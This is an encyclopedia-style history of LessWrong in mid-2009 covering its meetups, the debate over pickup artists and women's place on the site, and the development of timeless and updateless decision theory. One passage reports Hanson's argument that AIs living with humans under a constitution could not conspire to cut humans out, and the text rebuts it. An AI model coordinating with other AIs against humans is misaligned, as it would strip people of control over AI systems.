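# LessWrong from July to September 2009: decision theory, anthropic reasoning and the dispute over gender

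## The site in mid-2009, its meetups and the puzzles behind its debates

LessWrong is a discussion site about how people reason and how they might do it better. It opened in early 2009 as an offshoot of Overcoming Bias, a blog that the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky had been writing, with guests, since late 2006. Yudkowsky's essays there on bias, probability and artificial intelligence had drawn readers who wanted to post arguments of their own, and the new site let them do so. In the summer of 2009 much of the argument was about how a rational agent should choose when someone else can predict its choice. By September the discussion had moved to what you should believe if there may be copies of you. In July users also quarreled at length over pickup artists and over language that put women off. The site had very few women at the time. They made up 8.4 percent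 of respondents in *2011 Survey Results* (2011), which was triple their share in mid-2009.

### Who wrote it

The site ran on a modified version of Reddit's software. Readers voted posts and comments up or down, and the votes on a member's writing were added to the member's "karma". Newcomers needed some karma before they could publish a post. The vote totals on old posts are a poor guide to what readers liked in 2009, because people have kept voting since. Comment counts are steadier. For example, Wei Dai's July post "The Nature of Offense" had 173 comments in February 2018, according to the *Timeline of Wei Dai publications*, and 179 on GreaterWrong (2009), a separate front end that lists LessWrong's posts by date.

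Yudkowsky was the most prominent writer, with more than twenty posts in the quarter. Wei Dai, who wrote ten, was a cryptographer. In 1998 he had proposed b-money, a digital currency that the Bitcoin white paper cites, and he had been posting about probability, copying and decision theory to mailing lists since the late 1990s. Scott Alexander, who then wrote as Yvain, posted mostly on psychology and everyday reasoning. Other writers also used handles, such as Alicorn and cousin_it.

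LessWrong shared people and interests with the Singularity Institute (SIAI), a small research organisation concerned with the risks of advanced AI. Yudkowsky worked there, and its president, Michael Vassar, came to LessWrong meetups. *Singularity Summit 2009 (quick post)* (2009) gave readers early notice of the Institute's annual conference and named Hanson, the philosopher David Chalmers and Gary Drescher, a writer on decision theory, as the speakers most likely to interest them.

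That summer the Institute also had a group of interns in Santa Clara, California, most of whom lived together in one large house. One of them asked Yudkowsky whether he could split off any piece of the "Friendly AI" problem, his name for the task of building a powerful AI whose goals are good for people, and let someone else solve it and write it up. Yudkowsky wrote that the answer was almost always no, but that he could think of one exception, which he described in *Timeless Decision Theory: Problems I Can't Solve* (2009). He posted it on 20 July, and it set off most of the decision theory that followed. He advised anyone attempting the problems to read the existing literature first, and said he believed the interns' house had a copy of the main anthology.

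### Meeting in person

Readers had begun to meet before July. *First London Rationalist Meeting upcoming* (Wegrzanowski, 2009) gave one day's notice of a gathering on 4 April in the café above a bookshop near Piccadilly Circus. A New York group had been meeting on and off since Hanson visited in April. Bay Area readers could meet at the Institute's house, and their meetups were open to readers of both sites, so notices called them "OB/LW" or "OBLW" meetups.

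Hanson, Vassar and the interns were the attraction at the 12 July meetup in Santa Clara. The thread under Yudkowsky's notice, *Jul 12 Bay Area meetup* (2009), is the fullest account of any meetup that quarter. A nervous first-timer asked what to expect. One commenter said four to six full-time employees of the Institute would be there, and another put the intern group at sixteen, so there may have been about twenty insiders besides the ordinary readers. Afterwards one guest thanked the people who had presented their designs for artificial general intelligence and their theories about important diseases. Another also enjoyed it but wanted name tags, a host and a party game to break the ice.

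No further notice appeared for the rest of July or the first half of August. Then other cities joined in:

- **Pittsburgh.** On 27 August Nick Tarleton asked who would come to a meetup there. Six people answered his *Pittsburgh meetup survey of interest* (2009) with at least some interest, among them students at Carnegie Mellon, two people from Penn State and someone in Buffalo, New York, who was not sure of being able to get there. Tarleton then booked a room at Carnegie Mellon for 12 September, as he announced in *Pittsburgh Meetup* (2009).
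- **Santa Clara again.** The Bay Area readers met on the same evening. Yudkowsky's *Bay Area OB/LW meetup Sep 12* (2009) invited them to the Institute's house for what would also be his "2nd annual 29th birthday party".
- **Minneapolis.** Justin Shovelain and Frank Adamek, who ran the University of Minnesota's transhumanist group, called a meeting in the student union for 26 September. One reply to Shovelain's *Minneapolis meetup survey of interest* (2009) came from Ames, Iowa, three and a half hours away.
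- **New York.** On 30 September a member called MBlume invited readers to a hotel restaurant on 3 October, during the Singularity Summit. Under MBlume's *NY-area OB/LW meetup Saturday 10/3 7 PM* (2009) another reader revealed that New York already had a regular group. It had been meeting twice a month for about a month at a bakery on Broadway, and the organiser promised to sit there for two hours each time even if nobody came. The organiser had meant to announce it on the site but did not have enough karma.

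The record of these meetups consists almost entirely of invitations, and nobody seems to have written down how many people came. The invitations show that people in four American metropolitan areas tried to meet during the quarter. The pace picked up in early October, when Carl Shulman announced meetups in Boston and New Haven and MBlume set up a shared calendar. In *Less Wrong / Overcoming Bias meet-up groups*, Vassar offered to meet readers in Boston, Philadelphia, New Orleans and three cities in Florida during a winter tour. Scott Alexander now publicises meetups twice a year on his blog Astral Codex Ten, and *Meetups Everywhere 2025* (2025) lists them in more than 180 cities, organised with help from the LessWrong team and others.

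### Newcomb's problem

Much of what these people argued about goes back to a puzzle that the physicist William Newcomb devised and the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. In the version in *Timeless Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky, 2010), a superintelligence from another galaxy puts two boxes in front of you. LessWrong's writers call it Omega and stipulate that it is honest and predicts people extremely well. Box A is transparent and holds $1,000. Box B is opaque and holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. You may take box B alone or both boxes.

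Omega has already predicted your choice, and it was right in all thousand of the games you have watched it play. It put the million in box B if it expected you to take only B, and left B empty if it expected you to take both boxes. Omega has since moved on to its next game, so nothing you do now can change what is in the box.

| | B is full (Omega expected "only B") | B is empty (Omega expected "both") |
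|---|---|---|
| You take only B | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| You take both | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Causal decision theory (CDT) is the view that you should choose the act whose causal effects you expect to be best. A follower of CDT reads the table one column at a time. Box B is either full or empty, and your choice has no effect on which. If the chance that it is full is *q*, taking only B is worth *q* × $1,000,000, and taking both boxes is worth *q* × $1,000,000 + $1,000. Taking both is therefore worth $1,000 more, whatever *q* is. Philosophers call this dominance reasoning: if one act is better in every situation, and your act cannot affect which situation you are in, you should choose that act.

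Evidential decision theory (EDT) is the view that you should choose the act that would be the best news about how things will turn out. To see what counts as news you need Bayesian updating, the standard rule for changing your mind on evidence. You start with a probability for each hypothesis, multiply it by how strongly that hypothesis led you to expect what you have now seen, and rescale the results so that they add up to one. A hypothesis that the evidence flatly contradicts drops to zero and plays no further part. (That last step looks harmless, and much of the quarter's later argument is about whether it is.)

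Suppose Omega is right 99 percent of the time and half of all players take only B. Before a stranger chooses, the probability that their box B is full is 50 percent for you. It rises to 99 percent once you learn that they took only B. A follower of EDT treats their own choice as the same kind of evidence. If they take only B, it is almost certainly full, and their expected payoff is $990,000. If they take both boxes, B is almost certainly empty, and their expected payoff is $11,000. The EDT agent therefore takes only B, and would do so with these payoffs whenever Omega's accuracy was above 50.05 percent.

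Causal theorists defend taking both boxes, though they admit that one-boxers end up rich. They argue that Omega has decided to reward irrationality, much as another being might pay a million dollars to anyone who believes that the sky is green. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because that being pays for a mistake, whereas Omega pays anyone who takes one box, however they arrived at the choice.

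EDT has its own problem, however. In Yudkowsky's version of what philosophers call Solomon's problem, people who chew gum die of throat abscesses far more often than people who don't. The cause is a gene that produces both the abscesses and a taste for gum, while chewing protects everyone a little. Among carriers of the gene, 89 percent of chewers and 99 percent of abstainers die; among everyone else, the figures are 8 and 11 percent. You should obviously chew. But deciding to chew would be evidence that you carry the gene, so EDT seems to recommend abstaining. Some of its defenders reply with the "tickle defence": you can already feel whether you crave gum, and once you have taken the craving into account, chewing gives you no further evidence about the gene. But by its own proponents' account, the same defence leads to taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem.

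Nozick had noticed how alike the two cases are and challenged the one-boxers to explain the difference. Yudkowsky's preliminary answer is that a CDT agent itself has a reason to treat them differently if it can commit to a choice in advance. If the agent can bind itself irrevocably to taking only box B before Omega makes its prediction, it will, because doing so causes Omega to fill the box. If the same agent is offered the chance to swear off gum, it will refuse, because an oath can't change its genes.

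### Parfit's Hitchhiker and reflective consistency

The disadvantage of being asked too late is clearest in a story named after the philosopher Derek Parfit, which Yudkowsky used to open his July post. You are dying of thirst in the desert when a driver pulls up. You are both perfectly selfish. The driver is Paul Ekman, the psychologist who studies facial expressions, and he can tell when you are lying. He will take you to town if you will pay him $100 from a cash machine when you get there.

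You would like to say yes and mean it, but you know that once you are in town, paying the $100 will gain you nothing, so as a CDT agent you won't pay. Ekman sees that your "yes" is a lie and drives off. An agent that would have paid survives and is $100 poorer, while the CDT agent keeps its $100 and dies. The problem requires only a driver who wants to be paid and a passenger who can't make a believable promise, with no trick about rewarding the irrational and no being from another galaxy.

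EDT does no better, although it did well with the boxes. By the time you reach the cash machine, you already know you are in town, so paying gives you no further evidence that you were rescued.

The passenger in the desert can therefore see that their way of deciding will kill them, and which other way would save them. If they could rewrite their own mind before Ekman looked at their face, they would use CDT to decide and would choose to do it. A decision method is *reflectively consistent* if an agent that uses it and is free to replace it would choose to keep it. CDT fails this test whenever the agent expects to meet drivers like Ekman or predictors like Omega.

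It fails in a limited way, though, because a CDT agent rewrites itself only for the sake of what the rewriting will cause. If Omega made its prediction last week, a change of mind today cannot fill the box. The agent would therefore turn itself into one that takes one box when the prediction comes after the rewrite and both boxes when it came before. Yudkowsky's 2010 paper makes a similarly limited claim, that a causal or evidential agent given the option would imitate his preferred kind of agent "on a large class of problems".

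These puzzles had practical importance for people who hoped to design an AI that could modify itself. Such a system could discard a decision rule that it had reason to regret, and whatever its designers had established about the old rule might not hold for the new one. They wanted a rule that the system would have no reason to change. Yudkowsky wrote in July that he already had one that covered Newcomb's problem and the hitchhiker, which he tentatively called timeless decision theory, but that explaining it would take a long series of posts that he did not plan to write soon.

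## July: the argument over pickup artists and who felt welcome

Scott Alexander surveyed LessWrong's readers in the spring of 2009 and posted the results in May. Of the 166 people who answered, 160 were men, five were women and one preferred not to say. People who fill in surveys may not be typical of a site's readers, but no plausible difference between the two groups could have produced these numbers if the readership were evenly split.

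Yudkowsky had already raised the subject in April, in *Of Gender and Rationality* (Yudkowsky, 2009). He wrote that there is no such thing as masculine probability theory, so it was odd that nearly everyone who came to learn it was a man. He suggested that the site might draw on atheists, libertarians and technology enthusiasts, who were mostly men already, but he doubted that this was the full explanation and listed nine other possibilities. Some concerned the site itself, which might be too argumentative in a way that men shrug off, or might have male authors who attract male readers. Others concerned upbringing, since girls may learn that arguing is unfeminine. Three were about biology, including the idea that men are more drawn to strange ideas with a small chance of a big payoff. The last was that women were present but harder to see, because they commented less or chose neutral usernames.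 The survey a few weeks later gave little support to this last explanation.

Women who replied disagreed about the remedy. Anna Salamon suggested teaching "gateway" skills, such as how to keep your spirits up under criticism. She had read of an organic chemistry course where women did worse than men until the teachers added a session on rotating molecules in your head, though she couldn't find the source. She was not enthusiastic about recruiting women as a goal. She said the programmes for women in mathematics that she had attended were lousy, and she thought this was because such programmes tend to water down whatever made the subject interesting. Another woman said that a book about business culture had taught her to hear a boss's criticism as information rather than a scolding. She added that businesses were not going to change for her, but that perhaps LessWrong could, because it was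 full of people who were trying to change.

By early June the site had a post called "Mate selection for the men here".

### What Alicorn asked for

The July argument began when a commenter wrote that most LessWrong readers cared too little about social status, and that the men in particular cared too little about the sex with extremely attractive women that money and status would bring. Similar remarks had come up in discussions of pickup artists (PUA), a subculture of men who teach and trade techniques for seducing women. Alicorn had objected to such remarks often enough to describe herself as the site's feminism police. On 19 July she posted "Sayeth the Girl", in which she said that she was, as far as she could tell, the most active woman on the site. She added that she did not want the policing role and would like some help.

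She asked members to cut down on four things:

- comments that casually objectify women, or encourage others to
- male or heterosexual examples in posts that have nothing to do with gender
- sweeping generalisations about women without overwhelming evidence, because other people bear the cost when the writer is wrong
- fawning admiration of pickup artists who became famous by systematically manipulating women

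She also wanted more qualifiers when people wrote about sex and gender, and more attention to the advantages men have.

Alicorn defined objectifying someone as treating or discussing them as an object and not as an autonomous being, and she noted that this can happen to men too. The definition is broad enough to cover a shopper who thinks of the cashier only as a way to get the groceries paid for. Alicorn conceded in a note that people expect to be treated like that in economic transactions and that it may be fine there. So the definition alone doesn't explain why the remarks about women were worse than the shopper's attitude.

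HughRistik, a member who often wrote about pickup and thought it relevant to rationality, agreed with most of her requests. He wanted tighter definitions of "manipulation" and "privilege", and more recognition that men face disadvantages too. He objected mainly to how she described the site. She had written of men who wanted to talk in their own language without interruption, but men had attacked the comments she cited. One of them, pjeby, had told a pickup enthusiast that his problem was his own sense of entitlement, not the women he was meeting. HughRistik had also criticised pickup culture in comments on the site, for its crude model of women, its cynicism and some unethical techniques. Those comments got upvotes but no long threads, and he suspected that people preferred polarising discussions.

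Alicorn replied that the passage about men's language was a caricature, but she still gave little weight to the men's objections. She counted three people who had spoken up, including one she often misunderstood and herself, who did not want to be there. She also pointed out that some of the offending comments had gained votes, and on this point she had the stronger argument. HughRistik showed that the men were divided, which she had played down, but a newcomer who sees an ugly comment with a good score will reasonably conclude that readers liked it.

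They also disagreed about what to do. Alicorn accepted that some pickup techniques were perfectly ethical and did not object to people discussing them. But she favoured a moratorium on the whole subject because she doubted that a rule with exceptions would have enough effect. HughRistik thought this premature, because members who had read only her post might suppose that every discussion of pickup was like the worst ones, and because she had told him that most of what she knew about the subject came from LessWrong. He quoted a pickup manual whose author demanded honesty with women and despised men who cheat.

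### Yudkowsky's diagnosis and his rule

Roko, orthonormal, Yudkowsky, Scott Alexander and Wei Dai all wrote follow-up posts. Orthonormal thought the trouble came from analysis that puts the reader inside the group under study and the writer outside it, as when a woman reads a paragraph about what women respond to.

Yudkowsky replied on 21 July with *Of Exclusionary Speech and Gender Politics* (Yudkowsky, 2009). He suspected that readers were misidentifying what bothered them. A reader recoils from a sentence, looks for something wrong with it, finds that it treats people as means to an end, and concludes that this is why she recoiled. He thought she was actually reacting to being left out of the group the writer was addressing. The writer of a post that says "you'll still find women alluring" evidently hadn't considered that a woman might be reading, and the phrase excludes her even if she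 is attracted to women.

Yudkowsky tested this with a story. Frank's twin brother is about to be framed for murder, and Frank is constructing an alibi for him. He has already tricked a cabdriver into waiting outside an apartment for an hour. Now he needs a woman, any woman, to go home with him while he poses as his brother, so he propositions one after another in a bar. By Alicorn's definition, Frank objectifies all of them. But Yudkowsky bet that he could write the story without putting women off, because Frank uses the cabdriver in the same way and the story is as much for women as for men.

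If he is right about how women would read Frank's story, it shows that using people as means is not enough to produce the reaction. The story is weaker evidence for his own explanation. Unlike the offending comments, it doesn't leave women out of the audience or single them out as the people to be used, and either difference could make it harmless.

He concluded from this diagnosis that LessWrong should not make either gender feel unwelcome. In his view, if someone says they felt shut out, the writer should not argue that they misunderstood, but may argue that they took offence too easily. A writer who cannot see the problem should keep accepting the suggested edits. He applied the same rule to men, who he thought would not be driven off by one woman calling all men idiots, but might be by a long thread of women agreeing about it.

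Beyond that, he said, the site would take no position on gender politics, and people who wanted to fight about it should do so elsewhere. He said "we" did not need to discuss pickup there, and he was content to see the topic go if it was giving one entire gender the wrong impression. Users would enforce this by downvoting. He thought a score of −5 was enough to show the community's disapproval, and he saw no need to ban the comment or its author.

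The rule was less neutral than he made it sound. He expected readers to vote down anyone who called all evolutionary psychology (the attempt to explain behaviour by what helped our ancestors reproduce) a patriarchal plot, while he sympathised with a woman who felt shut out by talk of pickup. Those may be sensible judgments, but the rule was supposed to remove the need to judge which complaints deserve a hearing.

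### The case against the rule

The first long objection under the post came from a commenter who thought pickup belonged at the centre of LessWrong's interests. The commenter argued that attraction matters enormously to people's lives, that conventional advice about it is poor, partly because honest answers are impolite, and that discussions of pickup offered great insight into how attraction works. The commenter also valued the site for having few forbidden topics, and argued that if discomfort was a reason to drop this one, it was also a reason to drop race, religion and differences in intelligence, which would leave only trite or dishonest discussion. If Alicorn disliked what pickup revealed about attraction, the commenter thought she would do better to understand it and try to change it.

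Yudkowsky had not proposed a ban, but downvoting a subject until nobody raises it is nearly the same thing, so the objection has some force. The best reply began by arguing that the pickup theorising on the site was bad science, and mentioned feelings only later. Evolutionary psychology is about what all humans share, the commenter argued, so its practitioners should look for cultures that break the pattern and explain them. The pickup theorists looked only at modern Western men and women and went straight to explanations based on reproductive success. The commenter wrote that a well-supported theory should offend nobody and that everyone can ignore an obviously false one. The worry was about insulting speculation that some people take seriously and that its supporters have never checked against a less insulting alternative. This argument weakens the claim that the site would lose hard truths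 by dropping pickup advice, though it does not show that the advice fails.

One man gave Alicorn a moral argument for not taking women's stated preferences at face value. He said that men who respect women and do what women say they want will lose out to men who don't, so respectful men have to be as persistent as their rivals, but no more so. He added that women can protect themselves by turning men down consistently. But under this rule the least considerate men determine how persistent everyone else should be, and a woman who meant her first refusal has to keep repeating it.

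Other critics objected to the burden on writers. One said they wanted to leave because of a rule that required people to monitor their writing in case it scared someone off. Another thought that a rationalist should be able to see past irritating wording to the meaning, and that pandering to sensitive readers would weaken this skill. A supporter of the rule answered that readers on the internet have plenty else to read, so a writer has to earn their attention. He thought the effort would be small: use "they" for an unknown person or pick the pronoun at random, be careful with "you", and question generalisations that lack strong evidence. That seems right about pronouns, which writers can change without weakening their argument, but it doesn't settle what to do when the argument itself is offensive.

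People also disagreed about who could complain. Yudkowsky had written that if someone attacked evolutionary psychology as an insult to women, a female rationalist should answer. Several people disliked this. Alicorn, who foresaw that the work would fall to her, asked if she could deputise some sensible men, which also bothered people. Yudkowsky explained that he distrusted offence taken on someone else's behalf. Unlike the person who was hurt, he argued, someone offended for another person can't know when an apology is enough, and may feel that accepting it would show a lack of virtue. But because the site had so few women, his principle left nearly all the complaining to a handful of people, the burden Alicorn had asked to be relieved of.

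### Offence as a loss of status

On 23 July, when the argument had mostly died down, Wei Dai published *The Nature of Offense* (Wei Dai, 2009). He thought the explanations from Alicorn, orthonormal and Yudkowsky all had some truth but would seem arbitrary without a general theory of offence. He looked at other things that offend people: swearing where it isn't customary, leaving out someone's title, denying them a usual privilege, insulting their intelligence or ancestry, and making a joke at their expense. In his view these all involve status, because giving offence means implying that a person or group has, or should have, low status, and taking offence means defending someone's status against that implication.

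The three earlier explanations then become special cases. A non-person has about the lowest status there is. People who study others usually rank above the people they study, and anyone who analyzes someone, even casually, presumes to have more insight than that person. A writer who leaves you out of the audience marks you as an outsider, and outsiders usually rank below insiders. The comment that began the quarrel was especially offensive because it seemed to treat women as sex objects, who have much lower status than possible partners. Wei Dai enjoyed the irony that the same comment had accused LessWrong's readers of not caring enough about status.

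His advice was more even-handed than Yudkowsky's. He thought that lowering someone's status does them real harm, so writers should avoid it where their point does not depend on it, and consider leaving out a minor point that can't be made politely. But nobody can avoid every slight when writing for a large audience they can't see. Our sense of offence may also be too sensitive for the internet, if it evolved among people who could assume that an insult was personal and deliberate. He wanted readers to try to take less offence when an important idea can't be discussed without affecting someone's status.

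Many commenters found the theory obvious once they had read it. One of the sharper replies complained that it left "status" unexplained. This commenter proposed that we take offence when someone shows an attitude that could lead others to see a damaging trait in us, and when letting it pass would set a precedent. Such traits include low status, being less than a person and being disobedient. Groups can also set different limits for each. One group may tolerate impersonal treatment but not sexual interest, and another the reverse. If offence is only about status, the concept of status has to account for all these separate limits.

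A defender answered that each of these examples was about status, and that "will this lower someone's status?" is a question a writer can use. That is fair as advice, but it makes the theory weaker, because if every damaging thing that others might think of you counts as low status, no example could count against the claim. Some commenters looked for a counterexample anyway. If you run into a church picnic shouting obscenities, you offend the picnickers but lower your own standing. Wei Dai could say that you have shown them disrespect, though it is less clear what he could say about someone who drops a hammer and swears at nobody in particular.

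Another reply pointed out that taking offence can be a way to *gain* status, and that some people look for chances to take it. This mattered for Yudkowsky's rule, since a site that rewards people for spotting offensive language will get more people doing so. Commenters suggested sending corrections by private message, or adding a button that reported bad language without giving the user space to lecture. LessWrong's wiki entry *Offense* (2011) says that people feel offended when they perceive an attempt to gain status. This differs from Wei Dai's claim, since you can belittle someone without hoping to gain status yourself.

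Wei Dai ended by wondering why there was so little research on offence. The Harvard Gazette's *Why are you so offended* (2024) later reported a philosopher's argument that offence is about status, not hurt feelings.

### After July

The attempt to drop the subject failed. In October 2009 a thread of dating advice ran to 575 comments. A post in September 2010 proposed to take "the PU out of PUA", and in February 2011 someone drafted a plan for a series on seduction for heterosexual male rationalists. Not everyone had accepted an answer to Alicorn's original complaint, either. In *A Rationalist's Account of Objectification?* (2011), a man wrote that he had never understood why objectification was wrong and hoped that Alicorn in particular would explain it. In late 2012 and 2013 a series called "LW Women" published anonymous accounts by women on the site, so that readers could hear from more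 than the few who were willing to argue in the comments.

The July rule can explain little of the larger share of women in the 2011 survey. The number of respondents had grown from 166 to 1,090 since 2009, so most people in the second survey had not been in the first. In the 2023 survey, 10.7 percent of respondents gave their sex at birth as female. In 2024, when only 279 people took part, the figure was 8.4 percent, the same as in 2011. On a separate question about gender, 15.5 percent of respondents in 2023 and 11.7 percent in 2024 identified as women. These figures are higher because they include transgender women. The share was similar among readers of Astral Codex Ten, many of whom also read LessWrong. In its 2025 survey, 12.1 percent of respondents were female, according to *the general social survey and the acx survey*.

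## July and August: from Yudkowsky's unsolved problems to updateless decision theory

In *Timeless Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky offered the interns the problems that his own timeless decision theory (TDT) could not handle: a lost coin flip, a vote over a pie, and a game in which each player's choice depends on how the other player's choice depends on their own.

### The problems TDT could not solve

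Vladimir Nesov, a regular on the site, had devised a problem that readers call counterfactual mugging. Omega tells you that it has just flipped a fair coin. On tails it would have given you $1,000,000, but only if it predicted that you would hand over $1,000 on heads. The coin came up heads, and Omega asks you for $1,000. Yudkowsky had first credited the problem to Drescher, whose book contains a related puzzle with a transparent box.

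Before the flip, being the sort of agent that pays has an expected value of $499,500, which is half of $1,000,000 minus half of $1,000. An agent that expected such offers would therefore rewrite itself to pay. Yudkowsky thought that paying was the only reflectively consistent answer, but he couldn't derive it. By the time Omega asks, you know that the coin landed heads and that you can't win the million. He wanted to decide as if he did not know how the coin had landed, but he had no general rule for when an agent should set aside something it knows.

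Hanson had given Yudkowsky the pie problem at a meetup. Ten selfish agents divide a pie by majority vote, and six of them agree to take a sixth each. Two of the six then offer an eighth each to the four who got nothing, keeping a quarter each for themselves. Everyone in this new majority prefers the new deal to the first. But four agents are again left with nothing, so two of the agents with an eighth can propose a split into sixths to them, and the bargaining can go on forever.

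Readers recognised the situation from cooperative game theory, which studies what groups can gain by acting together. Its "core" is the set of divisions that no group has the power and the motive to overturn. Here the core is empty, because in any division the six agents with the smallest shares hold at most six tenths of the pie between them, and they can gain by outvoting the other four and sharing out the rest.

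One reader tried three players and got the same cycle. He favoured an equal split, because each player would average a third if bargaining stopped at random. But any two players can still vote themselves half each. Another reader pointed to models in which players take turns making offers and dislike waiting. Bargaining ends in those models, though the shares may depend on how impatient each player is. The reader who supplied the term "empty core" added that nobody seemed to have a really good solution.

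Hanson had used the example to argue that AIs living with humans under a constitution could never conspire to cut the humans out, because any new pact would lose to another. Yudkowsky did not intend to rely on this argument. The empty core does little to support it, because a majority can overturn the existing arrangement as easily as any other.

The remaining problem starts from the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Two TDT agents will cooperate if each knows the other is a TDT agent, because each expects similar reasoning to reach the same result. Against a good predictor, though, you want to cooperate only if the other player will cooperate exactly when they predict that you will. (If they would cooperate regardless, you gain by defecting.)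 The other player wants the same of you, so your choice depends on how theirs depends on yours, which depends on how yours depends on theirs, and so on.

Symmetry ends this regress when the players and their options are alike. Yudkowsky did not know how to end it for many agents with different options. His theory worked only if he could treat everyone else's behaviour as a function of his own choice alone.

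Readers found it hard to help with a theory they hadn't seen. One compared Yudkowsky to Einstein asking people to predict the temperature of black holes before publishing general relativity. Others offered to write the background posts so he could skip to the technical part. Yudkowsky had said he might give the write-up priority if someone let him do a PhD thesis on it. One reader replied that nobody would offer and that he would have to ask.

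### Wei Dai's algorithm

On 13 August, Wei Dai posted *Towards a New Decision Theory* (Wei Dai, 2009), which combined ideas from the site's discussions with some of his own and became the founding statement of updateless decision theory (UDT).

He asked readers to imagine being an AI's decision algorithm, with source code S. The algorithm receives an input X, a string containing all the AI's memories and sensory data, and must return an output Y. The question is how it should choose Y. Since this amounts to asking what S should be, "run S" doesn't answer it.

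If S returns Y instead of some other string Z, any program that calls S with input X will receive Y, which may change what the program does next. The choice also affects programs that never call S but contain a different routine that always gives the same output as S. Omega's model of you could be such a routine. Wei Dai then treated the physical universe as a program with S running somewhere inside it, so that preferences about the world become preferences about how certain programs run.

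The algorithm works as follows:

1. Its designers give S a list of programs it cares about, P1, P2 and so on, and a utility function U. An execution history is a full record of how a program runs. U gives a score to each combination E of histories, one for each program.
2. When S receives X, it considers every output Y it could return.
3. For each Y, a "mathematical intuition" module estimates how the programs would run if S returned Y. The result is a probability distribution, P_Y(E).
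4. S returns the Y for which the sum of P_Y(E) × U(E) over all the combinations is greatest.

The agent never updates on X. An ordinary Bayesian who sees heads gives the tails world a probability of zero. Wei Dai's agent keeps the tails world at its original weight and ignores it only if the agent's output for this input makes no difference there. In the mugging, the output makes a difference because on tails Omega pays according to what it predicts the agent would do on heads.

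Wei Dai wrote the mugging as a short program with smaller sums. The AI starts with $100. On heads Omega asks for all of it, and on tails Omega adds $10,000 if it predicts that the AI would have paid. With a perfect predictor, the AI ends up with these balances:

| Output on being asked | Heads | Tails | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | $0 | $10,100 | $5,050 |
| Refuse | $100 | $100 | $100 |

Omega can be a far worse predictor than this. Let *p* be the chance that Omega predicts payment if the AI's output is "pay", and *r* the chance if its output is "refuse". Paying is worth ½ × 0 + ½ × (100 + 10,000*p*), and refusing is worth ½ × 100 + ½ × (100 + 10,000*r*). Paying is better whenever 10,000 × (*p* − *r*) is more than 100, so the AI should pay if doing so raises the chance that Omega predicts payment by more than one percentage point.

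Wei Dai used an urn of five red and five white balls to show that an agent that never updates can still respond to evidence. Before each draw, the AI states the probability of red and earns a score that rewards accurate probabilities. Its input is the history of draws so far, and it can return a different number for each history. It gets the best average score over all possible orders by stating the fraction of the remaining balls that are red, which is 1/2 at first and 4/9 after one red ball. A Bayesian would give the same probabilities. The agent responds to evidence here because doing so raises its average score across all the worlds it cares about.

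### What he left open

The design relies heavily on the "mathematical intuition" module, which Wei Dai did not know how to build. The module has to handle logical uncertainty, which is uncertainty about mathematical facts that follow from what you know but that you have not worked out. Examples are the output of S for X and the output of Omega's prediction program when it examines S. Standard probability theory assumes that you have already drawn every logical conclusion from your beliefs. Wei Dai said that even the use of expected utility for this kind of uncertainty was a placeholder.

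Wei Dai soon noticed an awkward consequence, that an agent might do better by not working out another agent's move. Suppose two agents play the Prisoner's Dilemma in turn, and the second has enough computing power to simulate the first and predict its move. The second is then certain of that move, so it sees no remaining correlation between the two choices and defects. The first expects this and defects too.

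He also left open how to translate what people want into a utility function over programs. He made this task as large as possible by suggesting that the default list cover all mathematical structures, since nobody could rule out the physicist Max Tegmark's idea that they all physically exist.

The regress was no closer to a solution. In the comments, Wei Dai imagined two people who each build an AI to play the Prisoner's Dilemma once, with the source code hidden. He expected both to build defectors. One commenter replied that people who reason well about the same problem are correlated too, so each should count on the other reaching the same conclusion. Wei Dai then imagined a builder with a brain lesion that made him choose defection but left his skill intact. If everyone else built cooperators, this man would gain at their expense. Another commenter said the man had merely been lucky, since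 deliberately acquiring such a lesion would itself be a choice that others might copy. They couldn't settle this without knowing how strongly two strangers' reasoning is correlated, which required the missing theory of logical uncertainty.

### Yudkowsky's reply

Wei Dai asked Yudkowsky why he hadn't mentioned earlier that TDT was mainly about logical uncertainty, which would have saved people a lot of guessing. Yudkowsky gave in on 19 August and posted *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky, 2009), a list of ideas from which a well-read person might reconstruct the theory. The theory's central instruction is to choose as if you control the output of the abstract computation you are running, wherever it runs.

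The argument uses causal graphs, diagrams developed by the computer scientist Judea Pearl in which arrows run from causes to effects. In the example, a calculator on Mars and another on Venus are both about to compute 123 × 456, and you know the exact physical state of each. On the standard reading of the graph, learning what one calculator displays should not change what you expect the other to display. But if you learn that the Mars calculator shows 56,088, you can be confident that the one on Venus does too. Yudkowsky concluded that the graph was missing the result of the abstract calculation, which both displays depend on and which you had not worked out.

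A decision is also the result of a calculation. A CDT agent evaluates an act by changing the point on the graph that stands for its physical act and following the arrows forward. A TDT agent changes the point that stands for the output of its computation. In Newcomb's problem, arrows run from that point both to the agent's hand and to Omega's prediction, so when the agent imagines taking only box B, it imagines a full box. No arrow runs from there to the gene in the chewing-gum problem, so the same agent chews. In symbols, it picks the action A with the largest value of

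Σ U(O) × P(this computation yields A □→ O | rest of the universe),

where the sum runs over possible outcomes O, and "□→" means "if this were so, that would follow".

Yudkowsky reckoned that this solved 95 percent of the Newcomb-like problems he had seen in the literature, provided the graph was correct. He had no complete method for drawing the graph, particularly when one computation reasons about another without simulating it exactly. He considered the approach an improvement on CDT and complained that CDT's defenders simply take their counterfactuals as given.

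TDT still could not solve the mugging. A TDT agent updates on what it has seen before it compares actions. Once it sees heads, it stops considering the tails world, and no output of its computation could have changed how the coin fell. Paying now looks like a pure loss, so the agent refuses. In Parfit's problem, by contrast, whether the driver stops depends on what the passenger's computation will later output in town. Yudkowsky wrote that Nesov and Wei Dai might have solved the coin problem with UDT. If they had, TDT was open to the same complaint he had made about CDT, since a TDT agent would turn itself into one that pays if it had the chance before the flip.

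A commenter found another case in which someone who follows TDT would rather not send a TDT agent. Omega has two AIs that run TDT, and you supply a third. They meet in pairs to play the Prisoner's Dilemma, without knowing which opponent they face. If both cooperate, each earns 5, and if both defect, each earns 1. If only one defects, it earns 6 and the other earns 0. If you send a CDT agent, it will always defect. Each of Omega's AIs has an even chance of facing your agent or the other TDT agent, which will make the same choice it does. Cooperating therefore earns it 2.5 on average and defecting earns it 1, so it cooperates. Your agent earns 6, whereas a TDT agent would have earned 5.

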